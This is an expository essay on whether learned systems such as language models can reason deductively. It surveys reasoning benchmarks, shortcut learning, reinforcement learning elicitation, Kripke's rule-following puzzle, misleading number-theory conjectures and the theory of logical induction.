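| Label-first | Label-first | 100.0% | 99.9% | 99.7% | 99.0% |
| Label-first | Rule-first | 97.3% | 53.0% | 59.5% | 69.2% |

Both generators give each problem the same correct answer and differ only in how often each problem appears, a mild kind of distribution shift. A network that had learned forward chaining would be unaffected. Training on both sets together did not solve the problem. The resulting network scored 95.6% at depth 6 on new examples from the same mixture, but 55.2%, close to the 50% expected from guessing, when the label-first generator was adjusted to allow more alternative proofs.

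### An answer hidden in the number of rules

One cause of the failure is that a model can often guess the answer from simple counts, such as the number of rules. Adding a rule to a problem can make more adjectives provable but never fewer, so queries are more likely to be provable when there are many rules. In the rule-first data, the query was provable in 49.9% of the 6,860 examples with 38 rules and 92.7% of the 2,322 examples with 80 rules.

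This correlation follows from logic itself, so it will appear in almost any collection of such problems unless someone deliberately removes it. The misleading patterns in BERT's entailment data came instead from the habits of crowd workers.

Zhang and colleagues removed the correlation between the number of rules and whether a query was provable, for problems with up to 80 rules. They generated about ten times as many examples as they needed and kept a selection in which half the queries were provable at each number of rules. The BERT trained on ordinary rule-first examples scored 88.3% at depth 6 on this balanced data, down from 95.5% on the ordinary data, so it had been using the number of rules to predict the answer. A BERT trained on the balanced data scored 68.1% on label-first problems of depth 6, compared with 57.3% for the one trained on ordinary examples.

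Many other features also help predict the answer, and combinations of them predict it better. In the rule-first data, 90.8% of problems with 15 facts had a provable query. Among those that also had 58 rules and a certain average rule length, the figure was 99.1%. Only 0.9% of this group have an unprovable query, so a selection with equal numbers of provable and unprovable queries can keep at most 1.8% of the group. Keeping the same number of examples after balancing would require generating about 56 times as many.

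Zhang and colleagues conclude that nobody can feasibly identify and remove all such features. This is good evidence that cleaning the data is not enough to make a network like BERT learn forward chaining. It is weaker evidence about current language models, because BERT had to answer in a single pass, while a model that writes a chain of thought can carry out one round of inference at a time.

### Written steps on strings of letters

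In *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?*, Zhao, Tan and colleagues (2025, revised July 2026) tested models that write out intermediate steps. Their test environment, DataAlchemy, uses strings of letters and two operations. "Rotate" moves each letter 13 places along the alphabet, so ABCD becomes NOPQ. "Shift" moves the first letter to the end, so ABCD becomes BCDA. Each problem names two operations, and the model has to write the intermediate string and then the answer.

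Small language models trained from scratch on these problems got the whole chain right 100% of the time when the pair of operations had occurred in training. They got 0.01% of the chains right when they were trained on rotate–rotate, rotate–shift and shift–rotate, then tested on shift–shift. They got none right when they were trained only on rotations and tested on shifts.

The 0% result is weak evidence about reasoning, because the name of an operation is an arbitrary symbol. A model that has never seen "shift" in use cannot know what it means, just as nobody could infer the missing entries in Chang and colleagues' random tables.

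The failure on shift–shift is more informative because the models had seen both operations, but every training example that began with a shift continued with a rotation. The rule "after a shift, rotate" fitted the training data as well as "do what the problem names". The models wrote the correct intermediate string every time but almost always gave the wrong final answer, as the first rule would produce. Zhao and colleagues found that the rare correct answers were coincidences. For example, shifting and rotating the string ANAN both give NANA. The two operations give the same result for only 26 of the 456,976 possible four-letter strings, or about 0.006%, which rounds to the reported 0.01%.

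In a further round of training, accuracy on the previously unseen operations rose quickly even though only about 15 in every 100,000 examples included them. Zhao and colleagues take this as a sign that the models depend on patterns close to their training data. For shift–shift, it is at least as plausible that the models could already shift letters and only needed a few examples that contradicted the wrong rule.

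Another experiment produced correct answers with incorrect steps. Rotating changes each letter regardless of its position, and shifting moves the letters regardless of what they are, so the two operations commute, meaning that their order does not affect the result. Rotating ABCD gives NOPQ, and shifting that gives OPQN. Shifting ABCD first gives BCDA, and rotating that also gives OPQN.

Models trained only on rotate–shift and tested on shift–rotate got every final answer right but every intermediate step wrong. For one such problem, they wrote the incorrect intermediate string NOPQ, then the correct answer, OPQN. A test that checked only the answers would have given them a perfect score. When Zhao and colleagues used a third operation that does not commute with shifting, and reversed the order in the same way, the models got both the steps and the answers wrong.

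The models did no better with unfamiliar lengths. After training only on four-letter strings, they got every three-letter and five-letter problem wrong, often because they added or dropped letters to make the string four letters long.

### Whether small models tell us about large ones

In *Is chain-of-thought AI reasoning a mirage?*, Goedecke objects that the study's main model, with about 600,000 parameters, is far too small for drawing conclusions about reasoning in large models. He also argues that transforming letters is computation rather than reasoning, which requires choosing between approaches and sometimes abandoning one. He points out that people also rely on templates and fail outside their own field, and that the study does not compare the models with people.

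Zhao and colleagues partly address the point about size. They found the same pattern in models trained from scratch with up to 3 billion parameters, and in two much larger pretrained models they trained further on DataAlchemy problems.

| Test | Llama 3, 8 billion parameters | Qwen3, 14 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar pairs of operations | 100% | 100% |
| New pairs of familiar operations | 8.52% | 0.01% |
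| New operations | 0% | 0% |
| One step, after training on two | 0% | 0% |
| Three steps, after training on two | 0% | 0.26% |

These results show that size and pretraining do not prevent the failure. They are weaker evidence of how large models normally work, because the models learned the meanings of the operation names only from narrow training in a single format. A user would explain "rotate" and "shift" in the prompt, and this experiment does not measure how well a model follows such an explanation.

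Goedecke's distinction between computation and reasoning matters for open-ended problems, where the main difficulty is finding an approach. It is less relevant to formal logical claims, which require a system to apply a fixed rule correctly every time. A system that misapplies the rule fails this requirement even if people make the same mistakes.

### Two disputed studies from 2024 and 2025

Two well-known tests of large models, both by researchers at Apple, now matter mainly as history. In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) turned 100 questions from GSM8K, a popular collection of school maths problems, into templates and produced 50 versions of each with different names and numbers. They reported that accuracy fell for all 25 models they tested, although the drop was negligible for some, including OpenAI's GPT-4o.

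Mirzadeh and colleagues also added statements that sounded relevant but did not affect the answer. An invented example is that three of the notebooks someone buys have blue covers. These additions reduced accuracy by up to 65%. They hypothesised that the models could not reason logically and instead tried to reproduce reasoning steps from their training data.

Part of the evidence was that a model's accuracy varied between the 50 sets of 100 questions. For Google's Gemma 2 9B, the best and worst sets differed by more than 12 percentage points, but chance can easily produce such a gap. If a model has an 80% chance of answering each question correctly, its score on 100 questions has a standard deviation of √(100 × 0.8 × 0.2) = 4 points, and the best and worst of 50 scores will typically differ by about 18 points. The gap therefore adds little to the finding that the models solved some versions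 of a question and not others. That finding still matters, because a system that applied the right steps without slips would solve either all versions or none.

Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, repeated the main comparison with 20 of the open models. Their statistical method accounted for differences in difficulty between questions and did not treat 50 versions of one question as 50 independent pieces of evidence. Only 8 models showed a statistically significant change. The new versions also contained larger numbers than the originals, contrary to what Mirzadeh and colleagues had claimed. After Długosz and colleagues adjusted for this, the change remained significant in only 4 of the 8 models.

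A change that is not statistically significant can still be real, especially with only 100 original questions. Most of the original 25 models did worse on the new versions, but this is weaker evidence than it appears because they all answered the same questions. Długosz and colleagues did not examine the irrelevant statements, which had caused the largest drops.

*The Illusion of Thinking* (2025) tested models on puzzles that can be made gradually harder. In one, the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of discs from one peg to another, one disc at a time, without placing a larger disc on a smaller one. With n discs, the shortest solution takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves. Models that write a long chain of thought did worse than ordinary models on the easiest puzzles and better on puzzles of medium difficulty. On the hardest puzzles, both kinds of model failed completely.

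The Tower of Hanoi puzzle with ten discs requires 1,023 moves, so a model that gets each move right 99.9% of the time will complete it only about 36% of the time. A model that fails on large puzzles may therefore know the procedure and occasionally make a mistake, but its failure shows that it does not carry out the procedure exactly.

*Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025) also criticises the test itself, arguing that the models ran into limits on output length. At its estimate of 10 tokens per move, writing out the ten-disc Tower of Hanoi solution once takes about 10,000 tokens, while repeating all earlier moves at every step would take about 5 million. However, *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* (2025) repeated the Tower of Hanoi test with a budget of 30,000 tokens, and no answer was cut short. Output limits were therefore probably not the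 main problem in that puzzle.

In another puzzle, River Crossing, pairs of people have to cross a river in a small boat without breaking rules about who may be left together. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) points out that N pairs can cross in a boat for k people only if k is at least 4 or N is at most 2k − 1. A boat for three can therefore take at most five pairs across. The original study had included impossible puzzles, and failing to solve these is no evidence of weak reasoning.

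Newer models have made the broadest conclusions from 2024 hard to defend. QbitAI (September 2026), in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!*, reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of mathematics problems far beyond school level. That score does not establish whether an irrelevant statement can still mislead such a model, which would need a direct test.

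### Finding a rule from examples

These tests all require the model to apply rules, but others give it examples and require it to find the rule. *Inductive or Deductive?* (2024) separates the two abilities with a method called SolverLearner. The model sees pairs of inputs and outputs and writes a program that turns each input into its output. An ordinary interpreter then runs the program on new inputs, so the model's mistakes in applying the rule cannot affect the score.

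The models found a fully correct program in most of the tasks. They did worse when they had to apply a stated rule themselves, especially an unusual one such as addition in base 9, where 5 + 5 is written 11. How well they applied a rule depended heavily on how often the task had occurred in their training data. A learned system may therefore be able to discover a rule that it cannot reliably follow, in which case it makes sense to have a conventional program apply the rule.

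*Inductive Learning of Logical Theories with LLMs* (Gandarela de Souza, Carvalho and Freitas, 2025) tested whether language models could write rules in formal logic from facts and examples. For example, a model might see facts about who is whose parent and examples of people who are or are not siblings, then have to write a rule such as "X and Y are siblings if they share a parent and are not the same person". An interpreter tested each proposed set of rules and reported the errors to the model, which could then revise the rules. The researchers compared the models with Popper, a conventional program that searches for logical rules.

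They scored the rules by F1, which combines precision P (the share of predicted cases that are correct) and recall R (the share of true cases that the rules predict):

F1 = 2PR / (P + R).

The largest models were competitive with Popper, particularly when the data contained many errors and gaps, but no model outperformed it on long chains of relations, even though these have the simplest structure. On rules in which one relation can depend on several others, GPT-4o's F1 fell from 0.75 to 0.22 when the levels of errors and missing data rose from 0.1 to 0.3. Rounds of revision beyond the third did not significantly improve the results.

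The study also included rules that refer to themselves, such as one that defines an ancestor as a parent or an ancestor of a parent. Gandarela de Souza and colleagues removed all such rules from the models' answers before scoring, so results on those problems are little evidence of what the models can do. GPT-4o, the strongest model they tested, dates from 2024.

### One formula for several small worlds

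*INDUCTION* (Batzoglou, 2026) presents the most exact of these tests. Each problem describes several small worlds, lists which objects have a certain label, and requires one logical formula that picks out exactly those objects in every world. Because the worlds are finite, a program can check any formula completely.

Here is an invented example. Ann, Ben and Cal follow one another on social media, and Ben and Cal own dogs. Only Ann has the label. The formula

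∀y (Follows(x, y) → OwnsDog(y)),

meaning "everyone x follows owns a dog", fits this world. So does "x does not own a dog". In another world, Dee, Eli and Fay own dogs, but Gus does not. Dee follows Eli and Fay, Eli follows Fay and Gus, Fay follows Gus and Dee, and Gus follows Dee and Eli. The labels are on Dee and Gus. "Everyone x follows owns a dog" still fits, but "x does not own a dog" picks out only Gus. One could rescue the wrong idea by adding an exception for Dee's situation, which would make the formula longer.

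The benchmark's main task has 375 problems, with 4 to 10 worlds each. xAI's Grok 4 solved 50.7% of the problems, the most of any language model tested. GPT-5.2 solved 43.7%, GPT-5.4 43.5%, and GPT-4o none. A conventional search program designed for this task solved 65.9% when given up to 30 minutes per problem. GPT-5.2 solved every problem in the easiest group and none in the hardest. A common mistake was to replace a condition on all related objects with a condition on one, for instance by writing "someone x follows owns a dog" instead of "everyone x follows owns a dog".

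Batzoglou then tested the successful formulas on new worlds. GPT-5.4's formulas that were at most slightly longer than the intended formula matched the labels in 92.6% of these worlds, while longer ones matched in 24.8%. Harder problems might produce longer formulas, so he also compared compact and very long solutions to the same problem. The compact ones matched the labels in 86.9% of new worlds and the very long ones in 12.5%.

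This is strong evidence that models often fit the given worlds with a collection of special cases. It doesn't support the claim that short formulas are more likely to be true in general, because the benchmark was designed to favour them. The intended formulas came from a library of fairly short ones, and they also determined the labels in the new worlds.

In another of the benchmark's tasks, a formula had to fit the labels in seven or eight worlds but not fit them exactly in two or three others. GPT-5.2 succeeded on 82.5% of the problems. But because many different formulas met these requirements, even its short solutions were right only 7.2% of the time on new worlds labelled by the intended formula.

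### ARC-AGI and the effect of the harness

The ARC-AGI tests also require models to find rules, but without a formal language. François Chollet published the original version in 2019. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured input and output grids, and the solver has to work out the rule that turns each input into its output, then apply it to a new input. *Claude Opus 5* (ARC Prize Foundation, July 2026) reports a verified score of 97.5% for Anthropic's model on the original version.

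ARC-AGI-2 followed in March 2025. Its puzzles are of the same kind but combine several rules or make a rule depend on context. At its release, reasoning models scored below 10%. In February 2026, Google reported a score of 77.1% for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

ARC-AGI-3 replaces the puzzles with small games that come without instructions, so the player has to learn the controls and the goal by trying things. People can solve all of the games. When the test came out in March 2026, the best score by a leading model was 0.50%, according to the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3*. Claude Opus 5 reached 30.16% in July. In September, the foundation reported in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* that Astra scored 62.7% with one harness and 99.9% with another.

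A harness is the software that connects a model to a test. It shows the model what happens in the game, carries out the model's moves, and determines how much of the earlier game the model can still see. The 62.7% score comes from ARC Prize's standard harness, which works the same way for every developer's models and is the one ARC Prize uses for comparisons. The other harness uses features that OpenAI designed for managing the model's record of the game.

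Since both scores come from the same model, the 37-point difference measures the effect of the harness. Astra therefore probably failed many times with the standard harness because it lost track of what it had already discovered. Both scores are much higher than earlier models' scores, so the harness does not explain all of the progress.

Unlike a system that learns from a fixed set of examples, a player in the games can choose what to try next, as in Angluin's membership queries. Winning shows that the player's idea of the rules was good enough to reach the goal, but the player can still be wrong about rules that never came into play.

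### Whether reinforcement learning adds reasoning

Most of the strongest recent models have gone through reinforcement learning. It might teach a model new ways of reasoning, or it might only make the model use abilities it already had. The difference matters for generalisation, because in the second case the range of problems a model can solve depends mostly on its earlier training.

A base model, one that has not gone through post-training, can have an ability it rarely shows. If it solves a problem in 1% of attempts, it will usually look incapable if tested once, but it has a 92% chance of succeeding at least once in 256 attempts. In 2025 Yang Yue and colleagues found that base models given enough attempts solved as many problems as versions trained by reinforcement learning, or more. But the same year, Mingjie Liu and colleagues at Nvidia reported that longer reinforcement learning produced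 solutions to some problems the base model never solved.

In *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data*, Wang, Dravid and colleagues (2026) brought out hidden ability in a much simpler way. They supplied the beginning of the model's answer and let it continue, without changing any parameters. The base model Olmo-3-7B solved 42% of the competition problems in MATH-500 without a supplied opening, and 78% when its answer began with a full stop, a blank line and the word "Okay". A version trained by reinforcement learning solved 75%. For Qwen3-14B, the opening "Alright," raised the score from 72% to 87%.

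The researchers found these openings without needing the correct answers. They took 20 openings that the model was already likely to write, had it answer 30 problems 16 times with each opening, and chose the one that led to the most consistent answers.

To see what reinforcement learning changes, they split the probability of a response to a problem x into the probability of its opening c and the probability of the rest, y:

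p(c, y | x) = p(c | x) · p(y | x, c).

Reinforcement learning raised the probability of the effective opening from 0.14 to 0.65 in Olmo and from 0.04 to 0.58 in Qwen. After the opening, the original and trained models assigned similar probabilities to each next token. The base version of Olmo was about as accurate as the trained version when it continued openings the trained version had written. Most of the gain in these experiments therefore came from starting the answer differently.

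The effect of the word comes from the training data. In a late stage of Olmo's pretraining, 83% of the machine-written examples of step-by-step reasoning began with "Okay". Wang and colleagues replaced "okay" with "chicken" throughout a smaller version of this data and repeated that stage of training. When they started the new model's answers with "Chicken", it solved 37.2% of the problems, compared with 2.4% for a model trained on the unedited data. Because only the data had changed, this is direct evidence that the model learned to associate an arbitrary word with reasoning.

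The opening "Okay" still did better when the researchers limited all answers to the same length, so it did not help only by making answers longer. Some other openings made answers about twice as long but less accurate than those the model gave without any help.

This is strong evidence that reinforcement learning mostly elicited existing abilities in two fairly small models. It does not show that the same is true of the largest models, which get far more of this training on a wider range of problems. It also does not show how the abilities arose. Olmo had learned from reasoning that other models had written, and reinforcement learning may have helped produce that reasoning.

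## The argument that induction cannot yield logical claims

Some people would deny that a learned system can reason deductively whatever it scored on such tests, because their objection concerns the grounds for its claims. *AI reasoning capabilities*, a post on the Hugging Face forum, gives the popular version: current AI has "only inductive statistical capabilities" and merely simulates deduction. A stronger version has premises one can examine:

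1. Everything a learned system produces rests on a finite body of examples.
2. Finite evidence can make a conclusion about further cases probable, but never certain.
3. A claim of logic or mathematics, if true, is true in every possible circumstance, so only grounds that rule out all exceptions are enough to warrant it.
4. Therefore no learned system can produce such a claim with warrant.

The argument is compatible with a network writing well-formed formulas, and even being right on every input. Its conclusion is only that neither the network nor anyone relying on it could have adequate grounds for what it writes.

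### Whether learners perform induction at all

The philosopher Karl Popper would have objected to the word "inductive". He agreed with Hume that no number of observations justifies a general law, but he thought people arrive at laws by guessing and then looking for observations that would refute the guess, not through repetition. In 2024 the podcaster Brett Hall similarly questioned whether deep learning uses inductive reasoning, as researchers say it does.

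One can describe gradient descent in Popper's terms. The random starting parameters are a guess, each batch of examples tests it, and the loss measures how badly it failed. But the trained network still has to answer questions that were not in its training data, and Popper held that surviving tests makes a guess neither certain nor probable. Describing training this way therefore doesn't make the inference from examples to conclusion any more justified. But if, as Popper argued, only the testing of a guess matters and not where it came from, then a network's claim is no worse for having come from examples.

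The argument also assumes a contrast between people, who follow rules, and learned systems, which fit finite data. In 1982 the philosopher Saul Kripke published a puzzle, which he drew from Ludwig Wittgenstein, that makes this contrast hard to defend. Suppose a woman has never added numbers as large as 57. Someone asks her for 68 + 57, and she answers 125. A sceptic tells her that the answer should have been 5, given what she has always meant by "plus". According to the sceptic, she meant "quus", which *Meaning and Rule-Following* defines as

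x ⊕ y = x + y if x and y are both less than 57, and 5 otherwise.

Addition and quus agree on all 57 × 57 = 3,249 pairs of whole numbers from 0 to 56, and every sum she has ever done uses one of those pairs. The number 57 is only an example. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* points out that, for any person, some number is larger than any they have dealt with.

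Goodman used "grue" to ask what the evidence supports, whereas Kripke's sceptic asks what makes it true that the woman meant addition. The sceptic's target, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kripke's Wittgenstein*, is the common view that facts about what a speaker meant in the past determine how she should use her words in the future. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that Kripke was presenting Wittgenstein's argument as it had struck him and did not endorse the sceptic's reasoning himself.

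It does not help her to reply that she learned a general procedure, such as counting out two heaps and then counting them together, because the sceptic can reinterpret "count" in the same way as "plus". Nor does it help to say that she was always disposed to answer 125. Her dispositions are finite, because some numbers are too long for her to read in a lifetime, and they include a tendency to sometimes forget a carry. *Rule Following* adds that a disposition cannot make an answer correct, because applying a word against its meaning is a mistake, while a change in disposition from one moment to the next is not. Recalling what went through her mind does not help either, since no momentary experience contains all the answers.

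Defenders of dispositions often turn to ideal ones, meaning what a speaker would answer with unlimited time and without mistakes. But deciding which answers are mistakes requires already knowing which function she means. Other philosophers hold that meaning addition is a basic fact that nothing else explains. David Lewis suggested that addition is a more natural candidate than quus, an idea that resembles the preference for simplicity in learning theory. The solution Kripke finds in Wittgenstein is to stop looking for a fact that settles which function she means. Her community says that she means addition as long as her answers agree with its own, and corrects her when they don't.

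A trained network's parameters are fixed, so they mathematically determine its output for every input it can accept. But they do not determine whether an output of 5 for 68 + 57 is a failed addition or a correct application of quus. The people who use the network for addition supply the standard of correctness, as other speakers do for the woman in Wittgenstein's solution. An argument that a network cannot follow a rule because its behaviour is finite would also apply to people.

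### How instances mislead

Arithmetic is a good test of whether finite evidence can make a general claim certain, because computers can check far more cases than any naturalist could. Goldbach's 1742 conjecture states that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes, as 10 is the sum of 3 and 7. *Some discussions on the Goldbach conjecture* (2023) reports that computers have confirmed it up to 4 × 10^18, but that nobody has proved or refuted it. *A Lock-Free, Fully GPU-Resident Architecture for the Verification of Goldbach's Conjecture* (2026) still names that check, by Oliveira e Silva, Herzog and Pardi, as the benchmark in its acknowledgements.

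How probable do 2 × 10^18 successes make the conjecture? Suppose one treats the even numbers like tosses of a coin with an unknown bias, and regards every bias as equally likely at the start. After n successes in a row, the probability that the next m cases all succeed is

(n + 1) / (n + m + 1).

With n = m = 2 × 10^18 this probability is about one half, and it approaches zero as m grows, so the conjecture as a whole gets probability zero. If one instead gives the exceptionless law an initial probability of 1/2 and spreads the other half over the biases as before, the same n successes raise the law's probability to (n + 1)/(n + 2), which is almost 1. The evidence is the same in both cases, so the difference comes entirely from the initial weights, which are another form of inductive bias.

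Mathematicians base their confidence in Goldbach's conjecture on more than the count of successes. The number of ways to write an even number as a sum of two primes tends to rise, from 2 for the number 10 to 6 for 100 and 28 for 1,000, so an exception among very large numbers would be surprising. The philosopher Alan Baker argued in 2007 that this trend provides the real support, and that the checked cases are a biased sample because they are all small. Even 4 × 10^18 is tiny compared with almost all whole numbers.

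Two other conjectures show how misleading small numbers can be. In 1919 the mathematician George Pólya conjectured that, for any limit greater than 1, at least half of the whole numbers from 1 to that limit have an odd number of prime factors. Repeated factors are counted separately, so 8 = 2 × 2 × 2 has three, and 1 has none. Up to 10, five numbers have an odd number of factors (2, 3, 5, 7 and 8) and five have an even number. C. Brian Haselgrove proved in 1958 that the conjecture is false, and Minoru Tanaka showed in 1980 that it first fails at 906,150,257. Someone who checked every limit from 2 to 900 million would have found no exception.

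The Mertens conjecture uses a similar count but ignores numbers divisible by a square greater than 1. Of the other numbers, those with an even number of prime factors count as +1 and those with an odd number as −1. The running total up to x is M(x). For example, M(10) is −1. In 1897 Franz Mertens computed a table up to 10,000 and, according to the survey *The Mertens conjecture*, called it "very probable" that

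|M(x)| < √x for all x > 1.

Odlyzko and te Riele proved in *Disproof of the Mertens Conjecture* (1985) that M(x)/√x rises above 1.06 for some arbitrarily large x. One can treat this ratio as a sum of infinitely many waves with different frequencies. The waves largely cancel for small x, but the proof shows that enough of them eventually peak together. It does not identify a specific counterexample, and nobody has found one. There are none below 10^16, so all the direct evidence collected so far supports a false conjecture.

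*On counterexamples to the Mertens conjecture* (2025) proves that the first exception is below about exp(1.96 × 10^19), a number with roughly 8.5 × 10^18 digits. An earlier numerical study had suggested that it would be near exp(5.15 × 10^23), and *A new upper bound on the smallest counterexample to the Mertens conjecture* (2023) still treated that figure as a target. This extrapolation from computed values was also wrong, since its estimate was far too high.

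Counting instances thus leaves a general claim uncertain, but finite evidence doesn't always do so. A finite check can prove a claim about a finite domain. It can also complete a proof about an infinite one, as it did for the weaker conjecture that every odd number greater than 5 is the sum of three primes. In 2013 Harald Helfgott presented a proof, now widely accepted, that covers all odd numbers above 10^27 by general reasoning. For the smaller ones, he and David Platt constructed a ladder of primes with no gap wider than 4 × 10^18. Subtracting a suitable prime on the ladder from an odd number leaves an even number below 4 × 10^18, which the Goldbach check had already shown to be a sum of two primes. The computed cases help establish a claim about all odd numbers greater than 5 because a deductive argument covers the rest.

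### A market in sentences

The Goldbach example raises the question of how to assign probabilities to unproved mathematical claims. Ordinary probability theory does not allow for this uncertainty, because it requires that if A implies B, then A is at most as probable as B. If the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7, this follows from the axioms of arithmetic, so "1 + 1 = 2" implies it, and a perfectly consistent reasoner must be at least as sure of the digit as of 1 + 1 = 2. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) gives a theory for reasoners who have not had time to work out everything that follows from what they know.

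"Logical Induction" models beliefs as prices in a market. A share in a sentence is worth $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false, so a price of 75 cents represents a probability of 75%. The market sets new prices every day, while a deductive process publishes a growing list of theorems. For example, the list on day n might contain every theorem that can be proved in at most n characters in Peano arithmetic, the standard axiom system for whole numbers.

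Traders try to make money from the prices. A trader is a program that decides each day how many shares of which sentences to buy or sell, and its computing time may grow only as a fixed power of n. To value its holdings, one considers every plausible world, meaning every way of making sentences true or false that fits the theorems published so far and the meanings of "and", "or" and "not". A trader exploits the market if the set of values

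{ W(holdings on day n) : n = 1, 2, 3, …, and W is a plausible world on day n }

has a lower limit but no upper limit. In other words, the trader could make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount. The logical induction criterion requires that no efficient trader exploits the market, and Garrabrant and colleagues call any market that meets it a logical inductor.

Suppose the market prices "1 + 1 = 2" at 50 cents forever, and a trader buys one share a day. If the deductive process publishes the theorem on day 10, the trader has risked at most $5. From then on every share is certainly worth $1, so the trader gains 50 cents a day without end. Traders can also profit without knowing which sentences are true. If a trader spends $5 on ten shares in φ at 20 cents and ten in ψ at 30 cents, and the deductive process then publishes "φ or ψ", the shares are together worth at least $10 in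 every remaining world, even if neither φ nor ψ can be proved. To avoid such losses, the market's prices have to reflect the logical relations between sentences as well as the truth of each one.

Prices that meet the criterion might not exist if traders could react to prices in any way. For example, suppose a sentence means "my price today is below 50 cents". Traders should buy it if its price is below 50 cents, because it is then true, and sell it otherwise, because it is then false. Garrabrant and colleagues therefore require a trader's orders to change continuously with the prices, so a trader that buys at one price and sells at a higher one does neither at some price in between.

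They use this to construct a logical inductor. A program lists all efficient traders, gives each a range of budgets, and combines them into a single trading firm, giving less weight to traders later in the list and to larger budgets. Each day, a second program searches for prices at which the firm's orders can gain at most a tiny amount in any world. If any efficient trader could exploit the market, the firm could too, but these prices prevent the firm from doing so.

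The criterion implies that the price of every sentence converges, since otherwise a trader could keep buying it at a low price and selling at a higher one. It also implies that the prices in the limit are consistent probabilities, with every theorem at $1 and every refutable sentence at $0. Sentences that the axioms neither prove nor refute have limiting prices strictly between $0 and $1.

Suppose a program can quickly write down a sequence of theorems φ₁, φ₂, φ₃, … whose proofs rapidly become very long. The price of φₙ on day n is still guaranteed to approach $1 as n grows, even if the deductive process won't prove φₙ until much later. Garrabrant and colleagues compare this to the mathematician G. H. Hardy learning to trust Srinivasa Ramanujan's formulas. After Hardy had verified enough of them, he had reason to believe new ones that he could not prove.

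Distant digits of π illustrate how the market sets prices when it finds no such pattern. Let the nth sentence state that a certain digit of π is a 7, with the digit's position given by the fast-growing Ackermann function. For n = 3 it is the 61st digit, and for n = 4 the position is too large to write out in ordinary notation. Suppose that one in ten of these digits is a 7 and that no efficient method can predict which. If the market kept pricing the sentences at 6 cents, a trader could buy a hundred shares for $6 and eventually collect about $10. If it kept pricing them at 15 cents, the trader could sell a hundred for $15 and eventually pay out about $10. The trader can limit its risk by never holding more than one unsettled share. Since no efficient trader can exploit a logical inductor, the price of the nth sentence on day n must approach 10 cents as n grows. Each sentence's price moves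 to $0 or $1 only when the market has had enough time to settle that digit.

*A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017), a shorter presentation of the theory, calls the theory a partial solution. One reason is that the criterion guarantees nothing about the prices on any particular day. A logical inductor would still be one if someone set all its prices to zero on day 23, or on any finite number of days. It could therefore assign Pólya's conjecture a probability near 1 at the point where the conjecture first fails.

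There is also no general way to compute how long good prices take to arrive. Suppose a program could calculate, for any sentence and any margin, a day after which the sentence's price stays within that margin of $1 if the sentence is a theorem. One could then decide whether any sentence is a theorem by running two searches at once, one for a proof and one for a margin that the price is still outside after the calculated day. One search or the other would always succeed, because the price of a sentence that is not a theorem converges to less than $1. But no program can decide which sentences of arithmetic are theorems, so no program can calculate those days.

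The theory also treats a general claim differently from its instances. If Goldbach's conjecture were true but unprovable in Peano arithmetic, each case could still be proved by finding two primes that add up to the even number, and the market would learn to price these cases near $1. But the price of the conjecture itself would converge to less than $1, however many cases the deductive process confirmed. Garrabrant and colleagues note that no computable method can both have consistent beliefs in the limit and become certain of every general claim whose instances all hold.

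"Logical Induction" states that logical inductors are not for practical use, and nothing suggests that language models meet the criterion. But the theory defines precisely how inductive beliefs about logic can be reasonable, even long before a proof is found. It does not support the idea that induction from cases could replace proof, because the market's certainty about theorems depends on the deductive process that publishes them.

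### How a claim is found and how it is justified

Even if examples alone never make a mathematical claim certain, the argument's conclusion does not follow. Saying that a system's output "rests on" examples can mean that they caused it or that they are the only grounds for believing it. The argument works only with the second meaning, but facts about training establish only the first. If a network is given A → B and A and then writes B, its training explains why it wrote B, but the reason to accept B is that it follows from the premises.

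In 1938 Hans Reichenbach introduced the terms "context of discovery" and "context of justification" for this distinction. The logician Gottlob Frege had already relied on it in *The Foundations of Arithmetic* (1884). Many of Frege's contemporaries held that the laws of logic describe how people think. He replied that describing how an idea arises in someone's mind does not define it, and that explaining how someone came to believe a statement does not prove it. If it did, he joked, a proof of Pythagoras's theorem might have to mention the phosphorus content of the brain.

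Frege developed the case in *Basic Laws of Arithmetic* (1893). He argued that psychological laws are generalisations about what people take to be true, which can change as people do, whereas logical laws concern what is true whether or not anyone believes it. If we met beings who regularly rejected our laws of logic, a psychologist could only record that they think differently. Frege would ask who is right, and would call their thinking a new kind of madness. On this view, neither a survey of human reasoning, however large, nor the statistics of a training set could justify modus ponens.

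In the *Foundations*, Frege holds that whether a truth is a priori (independent of experience) depends on its ultimate justification and not on how anyone came to believe it. People sometimes cite his view against AI, since a language model learns from what people have written, and Frege excluded facts of that kind from logic. But on his view, the history of a belief can neither establish nor discredit a theorem, so a model's training does not discredit the theorems it states. For example, Ramanujan said that a goddess showed him formulas in his dreams, and mathematicians accepted those that they could prove.

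On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about the distribution of primes, in about six weeks of work with Claude, the company's learned system. He published the proof as code for the proof checker Lean. The Oxford mathematician James Maynard thought the proof likely to be correct and said he would be "98 or 99 percent certain", according to a news report quoted in Off the Kuff's blog post *Has the Riemann Hypothesis been solved?*. This was a probability for a logical claim, like a price in the market of sentences. Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) reports that the Lean community and the maintainers of its mathematical library confirmed the proof the next day. If this is right, the grounds for the hypothesis are now the steps of the proof, and they would be the same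 if a person had found them all.

Odlyzko and te Riele mention that the Mertens conjecture implies the Riemann hypothesis. Before 1985, someone could have validly derived the hypothesis from the conjecture, which had strong numerical evidence behind it. The argument would not have justified the hypothesis, because the conjecture was false.

The argument does succeed when a learned system makes a claim without a proof, because the only grounds for the claim are then the system's past record, which is the kind of evidence Mertens had for his conjecture. Defenders of the argument can also insist that when there is a proof, only whoever checks it is justified in making the claim, and never the system that wrote it. Each step the system writes still comes from a disposition it learned from examples. Whether this disqualifies the system depends on what entitles anyone to make an inference.

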